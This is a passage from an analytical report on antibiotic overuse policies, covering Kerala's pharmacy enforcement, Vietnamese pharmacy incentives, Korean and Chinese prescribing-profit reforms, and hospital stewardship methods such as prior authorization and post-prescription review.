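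India's 2013 price-control order covered nearly half of antibiotic sales by volume. Growth in sales of those drugs slowed by 0.3% a month after the order, according to *Evaluating the impact of price regulation (Drug Price Control Order 2013)*. Because the order and the prescription rule began within a year of each other, it is hard to separate their effects using national sales figures.

Another worry, as in Venezuela, was that sales would shift to unlisted drugs, because the rule left the older antibiotics under the schedule that pharmacies ignored. Farooqui and colleagues suspect a small shift of this kind, but the 0.9% rise they estimate could easily be chance. More troubling, sales of carbapenems and related drugs, which doctors use as a last resort, jumped by about a third when the rule began. *Antibiotic consumption in India* (Koya, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) found that private antibiotic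 use in India fell by 3.6% between 2011 and 2019. Over the same period, the ratio of WHO's first-choice Access drugs to its more closely guarded Watch drugs fell from 0.59 to 0.49, although Schedule H1 was meant to raise it.

### Kerala's crackdown

India's states enforce its drug rules, some more seriously than others. Kerala, with about 35 million people, adopted a plan against resistance in 2018 and decided to enforce the prescription requirement for every antibiotic, including those outside Schedule H1. In January 2024 it launched Operation Amrith, sending drug inspectors on surprise raids of pharmacies. Shops must keep sales records and display a poster saying that they don't sell antibiotics without a prescription, and the public can report offenders on a toll-free number. Pharmacies must also hand over antibiotics in blue envelopes printed with advice. By May 2025 the state had suspended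 450 pharmacy licences and cancelled five, and health workers had visited over 400,000 households, according to South First's *Kerala suspends 450 pharmacy licences, cancels 5 more* (2025).

Officials say that antibiotic sales have fallen sharply, but their figures differ. The state's chemists' association reported a fall of Rs 1,000 crore (a crore is ten million) from Rs 4,500 crore, or 22%, according to Onmanorama's *Sale of antibiotics drops by Rs 1,000 cr in Kerala* (2024). The health minister has put the fall at Rs 1,400 crore, according to Akshayakalpa, a company-run magazine, and elsewhere at 20 to 30%. Reghukumar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the state's health services, put it at 30% in *When policy-makers have your back*, citing unpublished data.

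The rupee figures are almost certainly wrong. In *Injectable antibiotic use in India*, Koya, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) used distributors' sales and government purchases to estimate that Kerala's public and private sectors spent about Rs 808 crore a year on antibiotics between 2016 and 2019. The reported saving is larger than that total. India bought about Rs 14,000 crore of antibiotics in 2018, so a base of Rs 4,500 crore would mean that Kerala, with under 3% of the population, accounted for nearly a third of national sales. Kerala Kaumudi, a local newspaper, put the state's annual sales at Rs 56 crore, which is far too low.

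The percentages could still be roughly right. A fall of 20 to 30% would be smaller than Chile's after 1999, and Kerala's threat to close shops is credible. But nobody has published a monthly series showing the earlier trend, or a comparison with a neighbouring state. The commercial sales database that Koya and colleagues used covers individual states, so researchers could use it to check. The chemists' association also attributes part of the fall to doctors prescribing fewer antibiotics.

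Reghukumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is too early to look for an effect on resistance. Kerala also brings in at least 60% of its broiler chicken, eggs and vegetables from neighbouring states, many of which have no rules on antibiotic use in farming, according to Science Chronicle's *Can Kerala’s policy to limit antibiotics misuse lead to reduced AMR?* (2025). Resistant bacteria could keep arriving with the food.

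### Why pharmacies sell

In Vietnam, Nguyen, Do and colleagues observed and interviewed 1,626 real customers at 360 private drugstores in nine provinces for *A National Survey of Dispensing Practice and Customer Knowledge on Antibiotic Use* (2022). Of the 487 who bought antibiotics, 82% had no prescription. The seller had recommended the drug in 86% of cases, and only 14% of buyers had asked for one. Sellers may still be guessing what customers want, since many fear losing customers if they refuse to sell.

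The penalty does little to discourage a sale. In 2013 the Vietnamese government cut the fine from between $100 and $150 to between $15 and $25 per violation. If a seller earns 50 cents on a course of amoxicillin and the fine is $20, selling is profitable as long as inspectors catch fewer than one sale in 40. That threshold falls to one in 250 with a fine of $125, and to one in 20,000 if the penalty is the loss of a licence worth $10,000. Kerala's suspensions may therefore deter more than a fine would, even if raids are rare.

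Competition makes it harder for a conscientious pharmacist to refuse a customer who has no prescription. The customer can buy the same drug at the next shop, so the pharmacist loses a sale, and possibly a regular customer, without preventing any antibiotic use. If every shop refused, none would lose customers to a rival. Inspecting all the shops can bring this about, but appealing to individual pharmacists' consciences probably can't. In the Hanoi trial, which combined inspections with training, the share of pharmacies selling cefalexin without a prescription fell from 95% to 56%, compared with a fall from 94% to 89% in pharmacies left alone. The trial was small and covered only one city, and a similar programme in Thailand changed nothing.

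Customers have their own reasons to skip the doctor. Half of the Vietnamese who bought antibiotics without a prescription thought their illness was mild, 31% wanted to save time and 12% wanted to save money. Waiting to see a doctor can cost part of a day's wages. Only 21% of those surveyed knew that buying antibiotics without a prescription was illegal, which is understandable when shops sell them openly. In India, distance makes seeing a doctor more costly, because about 80% of doctors work in cities while more than 70% of people live in the countryside.

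An official reminder does not change these incentives. On 2 December 2026 Islamabad's District Health Office told the capital's pharmacies to stop selling antibiotics without a prescription, which their licensing rules had prohibited since 2013. Geo News' *Islamabad bans sale of antibiotics without valid prescription* (2026) reports that the district's drug inspector will monitor compliance and that violators will face legal action, but mentions no new penalty and no more inspectors. Distributors sold 1.11 million units of the ten most used antibiotics in the city between January and March 2026, and about 61% were Watch drugs. These records give officials a baseline that many governments lack. If the order works, sales should fall in 2027 by more than they usually vary from year to year.

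India's central government has proposed amending the drug rules to put prescription-drug sales under CCTV surveillance, according to Mathrubhumi's *Prescription drug sales to be monitored via CCTV* (2026). Cameras could show whether a customer handed over a piece of paper, but someone would have to watch the recordings.

### Enforcement where doctors are scarce

Supporters of strict enforcement point out that most of these sales don't help the buyer. In the Vietnamese survey, 61% of antibiotic purchases were for respiratory complaints, chiefly flu-like illness, sore throats and coughs, most of which are viral. The sales can also do harm. In the studies pooled by Auta and colleagues, staff asked about allergies in only a third of consultations that ended in a sale, and told the customer how long to take the drug in about half. A fluoroquinolone can temporarily suppress the symptoms of tuberculosis,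 delaying diagnosis while the disease progresses.

Opponents reply that for many people the pharmacy is the only source of care. Laxminarayan and Chaudhury write that lack of effective, affordable antibiotics still kills more children in India than resistance does, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that a strict ban could cut off rural and poor patients. But these children were dying while Indian pharmacies sold antibiotics to almost anyone, so the lack of a prescription can't have been the main obstacle. Poverty, distance from any shop and parents' failure to recognise a serious illness probably mattered more. Enforcement could still add to the deaths by closing off the only place where some families get antibiotics.

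The size of this risk depends on how many of the people turned away reach a doctor. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers, 950 have a viral illness and 50 have a bacterial infection that needs treatment. A perfectly enforced rule, with doctors who never prescribe for viruses, prevents 950 unnecessary courses of antibiotics. If 90% of the 50 people with bacterial infections see a doctor, five go untreated. If only 40% do, 30 go untreated. Nobody has measured the real numbers. The 15 enforcement studies that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed recorded sales, resistance, pharmacy behaviour and public knowledge, but none followed the health of people whom pharmacies turned away.

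Prescriptions may also steer patients towards the wrong drugs. About half of the antibiotics that Vietnamese customers bought without a prescription were cephalexin or amoxicillin, both in the Access group. Customers with a prescription most often received cefuroxime, a Watch drug. They may have been sicker, but sending everyone to a doctor could increase use of the drugs that health officials most want to protect.

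Llor and colleagues propose a compromise in which doctors keep control of Watch and Reserve drugs and trained pharmacists can supply a few first-line antibiotics for infections they can identify from symptoms or a quick test. New Zealand lets accredited pharmacists treat simple urinary infections with trimethoprim. In Wales, pharmacists who tested patients with sore throats for streptococcal infection dispensed fewer antibiotics.

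The Welsh scheme would be hard to copy in Vietnam, where fully qualified pharmacists run only about 30% of drug retailers. The seller would also still profit from diagnosing an infection. But doctors are not necessarily more impartial. Laxminarayan and Chaudhury report that Indian doctors routinely receive payments from drug companies and pharmacists in exchange for antibiotic prescriptions, so a customer whom the pharmacy sends away may then see a doctor who also profits from prescribing antibiotics.

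## South Korea and China: gatekeepers who profit from saying yes

Until 2000, South Korean doctors sold medicines to their own patients. The national insurance scheme kept consultation fees low but paid a set price for each drug a doctor dispensed, so a doctor who bought the drug for less kept the difference. Pharmacists could also prescribe the drugs they sold. *Antibiotic Control Policies in South Korea, 2000-2013* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2016) reports that Koreans used 33.2 defined daily doses of antibiotics per 1,000 inhabitants per day (again "doses" below) in 1997. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 21.3.

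Profit should affect some prescriptions much more than others. Let $b$ be the net benefit a doctor expects an antibiotic to bring the patient, $w$ the weight the doctor gives to that benefit, and $m$ the doctor's profit from the sale. The doctor prescribes if

$$wb + m > 0$$

For pneumonia, $b$ is large, so the doctor prescribes with or without the profit. For a cold, $b$ is slightly negative because the drug costs money and can have side effects, so a modest profit is enough to make the doctor prescribe. Removing the profit should therefore reduce useless prescriptions and leave necessary ones almost unchanged. This assumes that doctors can tell the two illnesses apart and have no other incentive to prescribe, such as keeping a patient who expects a pill.

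### South Korea stops doctors from selling drugs

Korean officials first discussed separating prescribing from dispensing in 1963. *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008) recounts that they planned to begin in 1991 and then in July 1999, but opposition from doctors and pharmacists helped delay the reform. On 1 July 2000, the government barred doctors from dispensing drugs to outpatients and pharmacists from prescribing them. Taiwan had begun a similar reform in 1997, but let clinics keep dispensing if they had a pharmacist on site. This preserved the link between prescribing and profit, as doctors' offices beside Mexican pharmacies later did.

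Most Korean doctors joined several large strikes in 2000, and *Medicine and Society* (2004) lists the loss of the drug margin first among the causes of the conflict. According to Kim's *A Reflection on the Struggles 2000 around the Separation of Prescribing* (2001), the doctors won a government apology, a promise to revise the law and more public money for health insurance. To keep clinics open, the health ministry also raised consultation fees by 72% and prescribing fees fivefold, and insurance premiums had to rise by 9%. Doctors gained from the reform they had fought. The average clinic's annual income grew from 299 million won in 1998 to 338 million in 2001, Kim and Ruger report.

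The compensation was expensive, but there was a good argument for it. A doctor earns the same consultation fee whether they prescribe an antibiotic or tell the patient to rest. A prescribing fee is less neutral because it rewards doctors for writing prescriptions, though not for antibiotics in particular.

Park, Soumerai and colleagues (2005) tested whether the reform mainly reduced unneeded prescriptions by comparing how doctors treated viral and bacterial illnesses. The share of viral patients who received an antibiotic fell from 80.8% to 72.8%, while the share of bacterial patients fell only from 91.6% to 89.7%, according to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, a US government summary. This is the pattern one would expect if profit had been driving some of the unneeded use. A drug shortage would probably have lowered both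 rates by similar amounts.

But almost three-quarters of patients with viral infections still received an antibiotic. Either profit from dispensing had caused only a small part of the unneeded prescribing, or doctors kept up old habits and found new reasons to prescribe. The study also relied on the diagnoses that doctors reported to the insurer, so a doctor who recorded a cold as a bacterial infection would have lowered the measured rate of antibiotic prescribing for viral infections without treating anyone differently.

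Total use fell more, from 28.8 doses in 1998 to 20.1 in 2002, which makes sense because the reform also stopped pharmacists from prescribing. But separation doesn't explain the whole drop. Use had already fallen by 4.4 doses between 1997 and 1998, when Korea was in recession. In November 1999 the government also began reimbursing hospitals and clinics only for what they had paid for a drug, which was meant to remove their profit on drugs even before the ban on dispensing.

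Kim and Ruger doubt that use fell at all, because antibiotic production and imports kept growing. But their import figures count products and their cost, and both could rise if doctors chose more expensive foreign brands. Doctors did choose such brands, and high-priced drugs rose from 26% of clinics' outpatient prescriptions in March 2000 to 34% a year later. Doctors who stop selling drugs and only prescribe them lose a reason to look for cheap supplies. Foreign drug companies also began giving doctors sizable non-cash benefits, so some doctors still gained from prescribing.

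### The Korean rebound

In 2001 South Korea's insurance review agency began telling doctors how often they prescribed antibiotics, and in 2006 it started publishing each provider's rate for colds, sore throats and similar infections. The policy did well by this measure. In primary care, the share of patients with these infections who were given an antibiotic fell from 72.9% in 2002 to 42.7% in 2013.

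Total use, however, did not stay down. Outpatient use dropped from 22.3 doses in 2005 to 19.1 in 2007, then rose to 22.8 by 2009. Researchers have used several incompatible data sources for Korea, so comparing figures across them is risky. But *Changes in Antimicrobial Usage Patterns in Korea* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) used a single sample of insurance records and found that use rose from 15.9 doses in 2002 to 24.2 in 2013, an increase of about half.

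Part of the explanation is that doctors changed the diagnoses they recorded. In 2005 the most common diagnosis among respiratory infections treated with antibiotics was acute tonsillitis, which counted towards the published rate. By 2009 it was acute bronchitis, which didn't count, according to the 2016 review by Kim and colleagues. A doctor could therefore give a coughing patient the same drug and still look better on the agency's website. Kim and colleagues think this explains only part of the rebound, and the rest remains unexplained.

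More recently, use rose by a third, from 16.0 doses in 2021 to 21.3 in 2022, Dailypharm reported. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 expands oversight of prescriptions at medical institutions, according to *KDCA rolls out action plan to curb antibiotic overuse, lower resistance rates* (2026). The national insurer has also called for a review of whether it should pay for antibiotics for uncomplicated flu, Herald Corp reported.

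Resistance did not fall. By 2009, 77% of Korean samples of *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia, resisted penicillin and 84% resisted erythromycin, and both rates had risen over the previous decades. Total antibiotic use had returned to its earlier level by then, so Korea is a poor test of whether using fewer antibiotics reduces resistance.

### Patients who will buy the drug elsewhere

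Chinese hospitals had a similar incentive. From the early 1980s the government cut their subsidies but kept their fees low, and let them add 15% to the price of drugs. Drug sales grew to over half of hospital revenue, and antibiotics made up 47% of those sales. Doctors' bonuses often depended on the revenue they brought in, and some drug companies paid doctors kickbacks of up to 20% of a prescription's value. These figures come from *Using Audit Studies to Test for Physician Induced Demand* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2012), the working paper behind the team's 2014 article.

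None of this proves that profit caused the overuse. Doctors might prescribe antibiotics because patients want them, or because they wrongly believe the drugs help. In two earlier experiments, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent healthy people to doctors to report the symptoms of a mild cold. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 65% of them in two large cities and 55% in a rural area. In the second experiment, pairs of patients followed the same script, except that one said they had read online that people with simple colds shouldn't take antibiotics. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics to the patients who said this, but they may have assumed that the other patients wanted antibiotics.

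To separate the explanations, Currie and colleagues sent 15 trained students to 60 large Beijing hospitals between October 2011 and January 2012. Five students visited each hospital, making 300 visits in all. Every student described two days of tiredness, a sore throat and slight dizziness, with a temperature of 37°C, which did not justify an antibiotic under official guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned the students' roles and the order of their visits. One student at each hospital followed the basic script, and the other four departed from it in one of these ways:

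| What the patient did | Antibiotic prescribed | Fall in drug spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the basic script | 63.3% | (average 104.7) |
| Gave the doctor a pen worth 1.4 yuan | 50.0% | 21.8 |
| Showed knowledge of antibiotics | 43.3% | 33.6 |
| Said they would buy the drugs elsewhere | 11.7% | 66.4 |
| Showed knowledge and would buy elsewhere | 8.3% | 74.1 |

The patients who would buy elsewhere told the doctor that a sister-in-law worked at a drugstore and could get them a discount. They still asked for a prescription, saying they didn't know what to take. They asked only after the examination, so the request couldn't have affected what the doctor found. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 7 of these 60 visits, and none prescribed the more powerful second-line ones. An antibiotic would have helped these patients just as much as patients who bought it at the hospital, so the rate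 should have stayed near 63% if doctors had prescribed out of ignorance or to please patients. Once the profit was gone, it made little further difference whether patients showed knowledge.

The effect of giving doctors a pen supports the same conclusion. If they thought the patient wanted antibiotics, doctors returning the favour should have prescribed more of them. They prescribed fewer, which suggests they knew the drugs were a waste of the patient's money. This result is weaker than the others because the difference was statistically significant only after the team adjusted for differences between the students.

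The sister-in-law may have changed more than the doctor's income, because the doctor might have worried that someone who works at a drugstore would notice a needless prescription. That worry could explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it, since patients who openly questioned the need for antibiotics still got them 43% of the time. Lu (2014) also randomised doctors' financial incentives in China. In an earlier version of that study, doctors prescribed more expensive diabetes and blood-pressure drugs to insured patients than to uninsured ones when the hospital would make the sale. Currie and colleagues point out that the earlier version used only two testers, and that the result was no longer statistically significant without repeat visits to the same doctor.

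The Beijing experiment's more important limitation for policy is that none of the students needed an antibiotic, so we can't tell from it whether doctors would also neglect a sick patient who brought them no income. One reason to worry is that about a third of doctors who prescribed a drug under the basic script explained how to take it, but none did when the patient planned to buy it elsewhere. Removing the profit without paying for the consultation in some other way may reduce prescriptions but also worsen care.

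### China's hospital campaign and the end of mark-ups

The students made their visits during the first winter of a national campaign against antibiotic overuse. In 2011 the health ministry told hospitals to give antibiotics to fewer than 60% of inpatients, include them in fewer than 20% of outpatient prescriptions, and use no more than 40 defined daily doses for every 100 days patients spent in hospital. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* lists these targets. A 2012 decree made the controls legally binding. It required hospitals to warn doctors who repeatedly prescribed antibiotics without justification, and to take away the prescribing rights of those who continued.

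*Rational use of antibiotics in the context of China's health system reform* (Ping He, Qiang Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports that use then fell until at least 2017 among both inpatients and outpatients at 192 large hospitals in the national monitoring network. Doses per day in hospital had been falling since 2005, though, so part of the later decline might have happened without the campaign. Many evaluations can't separate the campaign's effect from the earlier trend. Li (2018) lists several that only compared 2011 with later years, including one of 65 hospitals from an informal network formed around a shared research interest. Hospitals that join such a network may well take antibiotic control more seriously than others.

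The government also abolished the 15% mark-up, first in primary care from 2009 and then in county hospitals from 2012. The second step came in the same year as the decree, so any fall in use at county hospitals could have come from either policy, but evaluations in Guangxi, Anhui and Hubei found no improvement in antibiotic overuse there after the mark-up ended. A national study of primary care, which the campaign had hardly reached, found no improvement either. The large city hospitals, which the campaign did target, improved. Ping He and colleagues conclude that the campaign worked and the mark-up reform did not. That seems right, but city hospitals also have better-trained doctors, so the same targets might achieve less in a village clinic.

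This seems to conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which profit had a very large effect. The results most likely differ because the experiment removed the doctor's whole gain from a sale, while the reform removed only the hospital's mark-up. On drugs that cost the hospital 100 yuan, abolishing the mark-up takes away 15 yuan of hospital income. The doctor could still collect a kickback of up to 20% of the sale, and county hospitals still based pay on the quantity and revenue of services. Weak diagnosis was another obstacle, because a rural doctor who can't tell a viral infection from a bacterial one may prescribe an antibiotic just in case, whether or not it is profitable.

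Abolishing the mark-up also made drugs cheaper, which could increase demand. *The Effects of County Public Hospital Reform on the Consumption and Costs*, a study in Jiangsu province, suggests that patients asked for more antibiotic injections because they could now afford them and thought them stronger than pills.

China's reforms aimed partly to reduce resistance, but Ping He and colleagues give no figures on whether it fell, even though China had a monitoring network of over 1,000 hospitals. Hospital records also miss much of the country's antibiotic use. The reforms mostly left out private clinics, which often charge no consultation fee and depend on drug sales for income. Pharmacies kept selling antibiotics without a prescription, so a patient whose hospital doctor refused one could usually buy it nearby. *Widespread illegal sales of antibiotics in Chinese pharmacies* found media reports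 of only 12 convictions between 2008 and 2011.

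## Hospitals: approval before use compared with review afterwards

Hospital doctors in Europe and North America usually earn nothing from the antibiotics they prescribe, so removing a profit motive, as South Korea did, would change little there. Yet they prescribe antibiotics badly in about half of cases, according to Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, which summarises a 2017 review by Davey and colleagues. One reason is that doctors have to choose a drug before they know which ones will work, because a laboratory may need two or three days to grow the bacteria from a patient's blood and test drugs against them. A broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria, is the cautious choice for that patient, but the resistance it encourages will mostly harm later patients.

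### One patient with suspected sepsis

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with a urinary infection, a fever and falling blood pressure. The doctor suspects sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, and wants to give meropenem, a carbapenem that the hospital restricts.

Under prior authorization, the doctor phones an infectious-disease specialist or pharmacist, describes the patient and asks for meropenem. The expert may agree, or may suggest ceftriaxone, a more ordinary antibiotic, if the patient has no history of resistant bacteria. This can prevent a needless course of meropenem, but the patient waits while the doctor reaches the expert and they discuss the case. The expert has not seen her and relies on the doctor's description. If the expert refuses meropenem and her bacteria turn out to be resistant to ceftriaxone, she spends her first days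 on a drug that doesn't work. If the expert approves meropenem, the hospital might not check later whether she still needs it.

Under review with feedback, the doctor gives meropenem at once, and a reviewer reads the patient's chart two or three days later. By then the laboratory has found *E. coli* that ceftriaxone can kill, so the reviewer advises a switch. The reviewer knows far more than the expert on the phone did, but the patient has already had days of a drug she didn't need. In four large American trials known as INSPIRE, patients received 38 to 44% of their antibiotic doses in the first three days, according to CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. A review on day three comes too late to affect those doses.

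Requiring approval can delay treatment. At one hospital, patients more often waited over an hour for an urgent antibiotic when the drug needed approval. At night, that hospital waived approval for the first dose, which protects patients with sepsis but gives up some control.

Review also has practical problems. Doctors can ignore the reviewer's advice, although in a Lebanese hospital they accepted it 88.5% of the time, and days of treatment fell by a quarter (*The Impact of a Post-Prescription Review and Feedback Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*). Review also takes a lot of skilled labour, because someone has to read each chart and talk to each doctor. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, a 2023 review article, reports that some experts would therefore limit review to certain patients, such as those in intensive care or on several antibiotics.

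### Effects on prescribing and deaths

Davey and colleagues found 221 studies published up to January 2015, 58 of them randomised trials. They divided the measures studied into two kinds. Restriction uses rules, such as prior authorization, to reduce a doctor's opportunity to prescribe. Enablement makes good prescribing easier, for example through advice or feedback.

Prescribing clearly improved. In 29 randomised trials, the share of patients whose treatment followed hospital policy rose from 43% to 58%. In 14 trials, the average antibiotic course fell from 11 days to about nine. Almost two-thirds of the randomised trials had a high risk of bias, but the results were similar when the reviewers used only the better ones. They thought more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change the conclusion.

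The intervention did not seem to increase deaths. In 28 trials with 15,827 patients, 11% died with or without it, and the confidence interval makes an increase of even one percentage point unlikely. Patients also went home about a day earlier with the intervention.

This is good evidence that hospitals can cut antibiotic use safely, but weaker evidence that approval rules are safe, because the trials of prescribing mostly tested enablement rather than restriction. The trials that counted deaths probably had a similar mix. Cochrane reports low-certainty evidence, from one randomised trial and six other studies, that restriction may delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and the doctors they supervise. It calls for more research on the unintended effects of restriction.

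Restriction and enablement each improved compliance with policy, and restriction worked better when hospitals combined it with enablement. Only 13 of the 29 restrictive programmes in the time-series studies combined the two. Feedback made enablement more effective, but only 4 of 23 randomised trials of enablement included it. Many hospitals were apparently not giving doctors feedback, even though it is the easiest way to improve a rule.

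### The two methods compared directly

Most studies compare a stewardship programme with no programme, so they don't help a hospital choose between the two methods. In a crossover trial, researchers assigned two medical teams to prior authorization and two to review with feedback, then swapped them after four months. About 2,700 patients were admitted under each method. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 29% of patients under prior authorization and 27% under review. At least two clinicians trained in infectious disease judged whether each treatment followed the hospital's guidelines.

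| Method | Treatment against guidelines, day 1 | Treatment against guidelines, day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 34% | 41% |
| Review with feedback | 57% | 36% |

Each method worked best at the point where the expert stepped in. Approval before use led to better first choices of antibiotic, but compliance then fell, probably because new test results made some treatments unnecessary and nobody reconsidered them. Review afterwards let more bad choices through on the first day but corrected many of them by the third.

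Median antibiotic use was a quarter lower under review than under approval. Use fell during review and stayed roughly level during approval, whichever method the teams began with. Most of a long course comes after the third day, so shortening courses can save more antibiotic than improving the first choice of drug.

The trial was small, and the researchers did not randomise individual patients. Teams that had started with review may have kept some of its habits after the switch, which would make approval look better in the second period than it was. Evidence from another hospital favours approval. When that hospital replaced approval with review, antibiotic use rose, including use of drugs with broad activity against Gram-negative bacteria, the large group that includes *E. coli*. The better method may depend on what a hospital did before and how good its reviewers are.

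Approval also needs an expert who can answer the phone. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, tried both methods in a trial with 2,692 patients. Strict approval was unworkable in these smaller hospitals, so they used a modified version that required approval only after the first dose. Review identified more inappropriate treatment and lowered antibiotic use compared with this version. But the modified version does not control the first dose, where approval had its advantage in the crossover trial.

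Hospitals could use both methods, requiring approval for the first choice of antibiotic and reviewing it on the third day. This would probably combine the better figure in each column of the table, but it would also take more expert time than either method alone.

### Whether resistant infections fell

*Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017) pooled 32 studies from 20 countries to see whether hospital programmes reduced resistance itself. It counted both infections and colonisation, in which a patient carries the bacteria without being ill. Measured per day of patient care, multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by 51% after programmes began, MRSA (a resistant staphylococcus) by 37%, and *Clostridium difficile* (a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment) by 32%. Vancomycin-resistant enterococci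 did not decline.

These figures probably overstate what antibiotic control achieved. Seventeen of the 32 studies only compared the periods before and after a programme. Hospitals tend to start programmes when resistant infections are unusually common, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. Resistance fell by an average of 34% in the before-and-after studies but rose by an average of 20% in the six studies that used an interrupted time series, although that increase was not statistically significant.

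Another problem is that in ten of the studies, hospitals changed infection control at the same time. An intensive care unit in Thailand, for example, also isolated patients, improved cleaning and handwashing, and bathed patients in disinfectant. Cases of extremely resistant *Acinetobacter* fell from 33 in 2,889 patient-days to 2 in 1,324, but there's no way to know how much of that fall came from the antibiotic programme. Across the review, resistance fell by 66% where hospitals also improved hand hygiene and by 17% where they did not. The 17% figure is a better guide to the effect of antibiotic control alone.

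The 51% figure also depends on how the studies were pooled. In the raw counts given by NIHR, Britain's public funder of health research, cases of multidrug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by 38%, from 598 before the programmes to 374 after, over almost equal numbers of patient-days. The pooled estimate is larger because the statistical model gives small studies more weight than their number of patients would, and several of those studies reported very large drops.

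Resistance fell by 34% in programmes with review and feedback and by 23% in programmes with restrictions. The margins of error overlap and many of the hospitals used both methods, so this difference is not enough to conclude that review reduces resistance more.

Davey and colleagues were more cautious about the same question. Across 11 studies, they found a median reduction of 13% in resistant Gram-negative bacteria, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35% fall to a 25% rise, which they concluded was too much variation for a reliable estimate. Hospital programmes almost certainly improve prescribing. They may also reduce resistance, but the size of that reduction is still unclear.

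### Doctors who wait until the approvers go home

An approval rule also changes how doctors behave towards the approver. At an American teaching hospital, doctors needed approval for restricted antibiotics between 8 am and 10 pm, but not overnight. In *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues (2007) found that restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders between 10 and 11 pm, compared with 49.9% during the rest of the day. For every 43 unrestricted orders in that hour, doctors placed 57 restricted ones instead of the usual 43, so about a quarter of the restricted orders were extra.

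Some patients admitted late in the evening may have been sicker, which would also raise the share of restricted drugs. But when the approvers returned in the morning, they stopped many of the late orders. Among surgical patients, 60.0% of restricted treatments ordered between 10 and 11 pm continued, compared with 98.1% of those ordered between 9 and 10 pm. Among other patients, the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%.

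LaRosa and colleagues take this as a sign that the late orders were more often unnecessary. Part of the gap was inevitable, though, because the approvers had already accepted the earlier orders and were unlikely to reverse themselves the next day. The comparison still suggests that approvers turn down a fair number of the requests they review, and that some doctors know this and wait to place their orders.

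*Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, a US government summary of the study, notes that some doctors find approval calls inconvenient, stressful and time-consuming. A doctor who waits from nine until ten to avoid the call leaves the patient without the drug for an hour. If the patient needed it, the rule has delayed treatment without any expert reviewing the case. Having approvers on duty overnight would prevent this, but it's expensive. Approvers could instead review every overnight order early the next morning, as this hospital's staff evidently did, so that a doctor who waits gains only one dose rather than a whole course.

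### Approvers with the wrong facts

The expert on the phone has to rely on the doctor's description of the patient. *Effect of communication errors during calls to an antimicrobial stewardship program* (2007) compared what doctors told approvers at a teaching hospital with the patients' medical records. A panel of experts read summaries of those records and judged the approvers' advice. The analysis covered 163 of 200 calls, because the panel could not agree on the rest.

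When the doctor had given inaccurate information, the odds that the approver gave inappropriate advice were 2.2 times as high. If, for instance, approvers gave bad advice in a fifth of calls with accurate information, they would give it in just over a third of calls with errors. Mistakes about laboratory results mattered most, with an odds ratio of 7.5. Mistakes in other types of information had no clear effect on their own.

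The panel's most common objection was that the patient needed no antibiotic at all. The approvers therefore often erred by permitting a drug, and a hospital that judged them only by complaints about refusals would miss these errors. The study does not show whether doctors were careless or distorted the facts to get the drug they wanted. The remedy for both is for the approver to open the patient's record during the call and check the laboratory results.

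### From cephalosporins to imipenem

Even when doctors obey a restriction, bacteria may become resistant to another drug instead. In the early 1990s, a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York, had an outbreak of *Klebsiella* that could break down cephalosporins, a large family of common antibiotics. Restricting the newer cephalosporins did not stop the outbreak, and by 1995 almost a fifth of the *Klebsiella* samples were resistant. In 1996 the hospital required approval for nearly all cephalosporins, with exceptions for conditions such as meningitis.

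Rahal, Urban and colleagues (1998) compared the two years and found that cephalosporin use fell by 80%, while resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 44% across the hospital and by 71% in intensive care. But doctors turned to imipenem, a carbapenem, instead. Muder (1999) reports in *Antibiotic controls* that imipenem use rose by 141%, from 197 to 474 grams a month. Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that causes serious infections in hospital patients, then rose by 69%. An editorial published with the study likened this to "squeezing a balloon".

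Muder, an epidemiologist at another hospital, has little doubt that the extra imipenem caused the extra resistance. A two-year comparison without a control hospital can't prove this, but the explanation fits what biologists know about selection pressure.

Imipenem needed approval both before and after the change, so the hospital's approvers had to grant the requests for it. Venezuelan customers, by contrast, could have switched to penicillins, which were unrestricted. The approvers probably had good reasons in each case, since imipenem still worked against the resistant *Klebsiella* and competing drugs were now restricted. But an approver who looks at one patient at a time can miss a rise in total use, so someone also has to monitor how much the permitted alternatives are used.

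Rahal and colleagues argue that the hospital gained overall, because all but one of the imipenem-resistant samples remained susceptible to other antibiotics, while resistance in *Klebsiella* extended to several drugs. Muder objects that the study did not report infection rates or deaths, the hospital's total antibiotic use, or changes in other resistant bacteria. These objections are fair, and without that information we can't tell whether the hospital gained overall.

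Substituting one antibiotic for another does not always do harm. At a British hospital in the meta-analysis by Baur and colleagues, staff restricted cephalosporins and quinolones to control *C. difficile*. Use of penicillins and of drugs against *Pseudomonas* went up, but the rate of *C. difficile* infection fell by almost half. The hospital also created a dedicated ward for infected patients and improved hand hygiene, which may explain part of the drop. Planners should choose an acceptable alternative before they impose a restriction.

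### Showing doctors the risk

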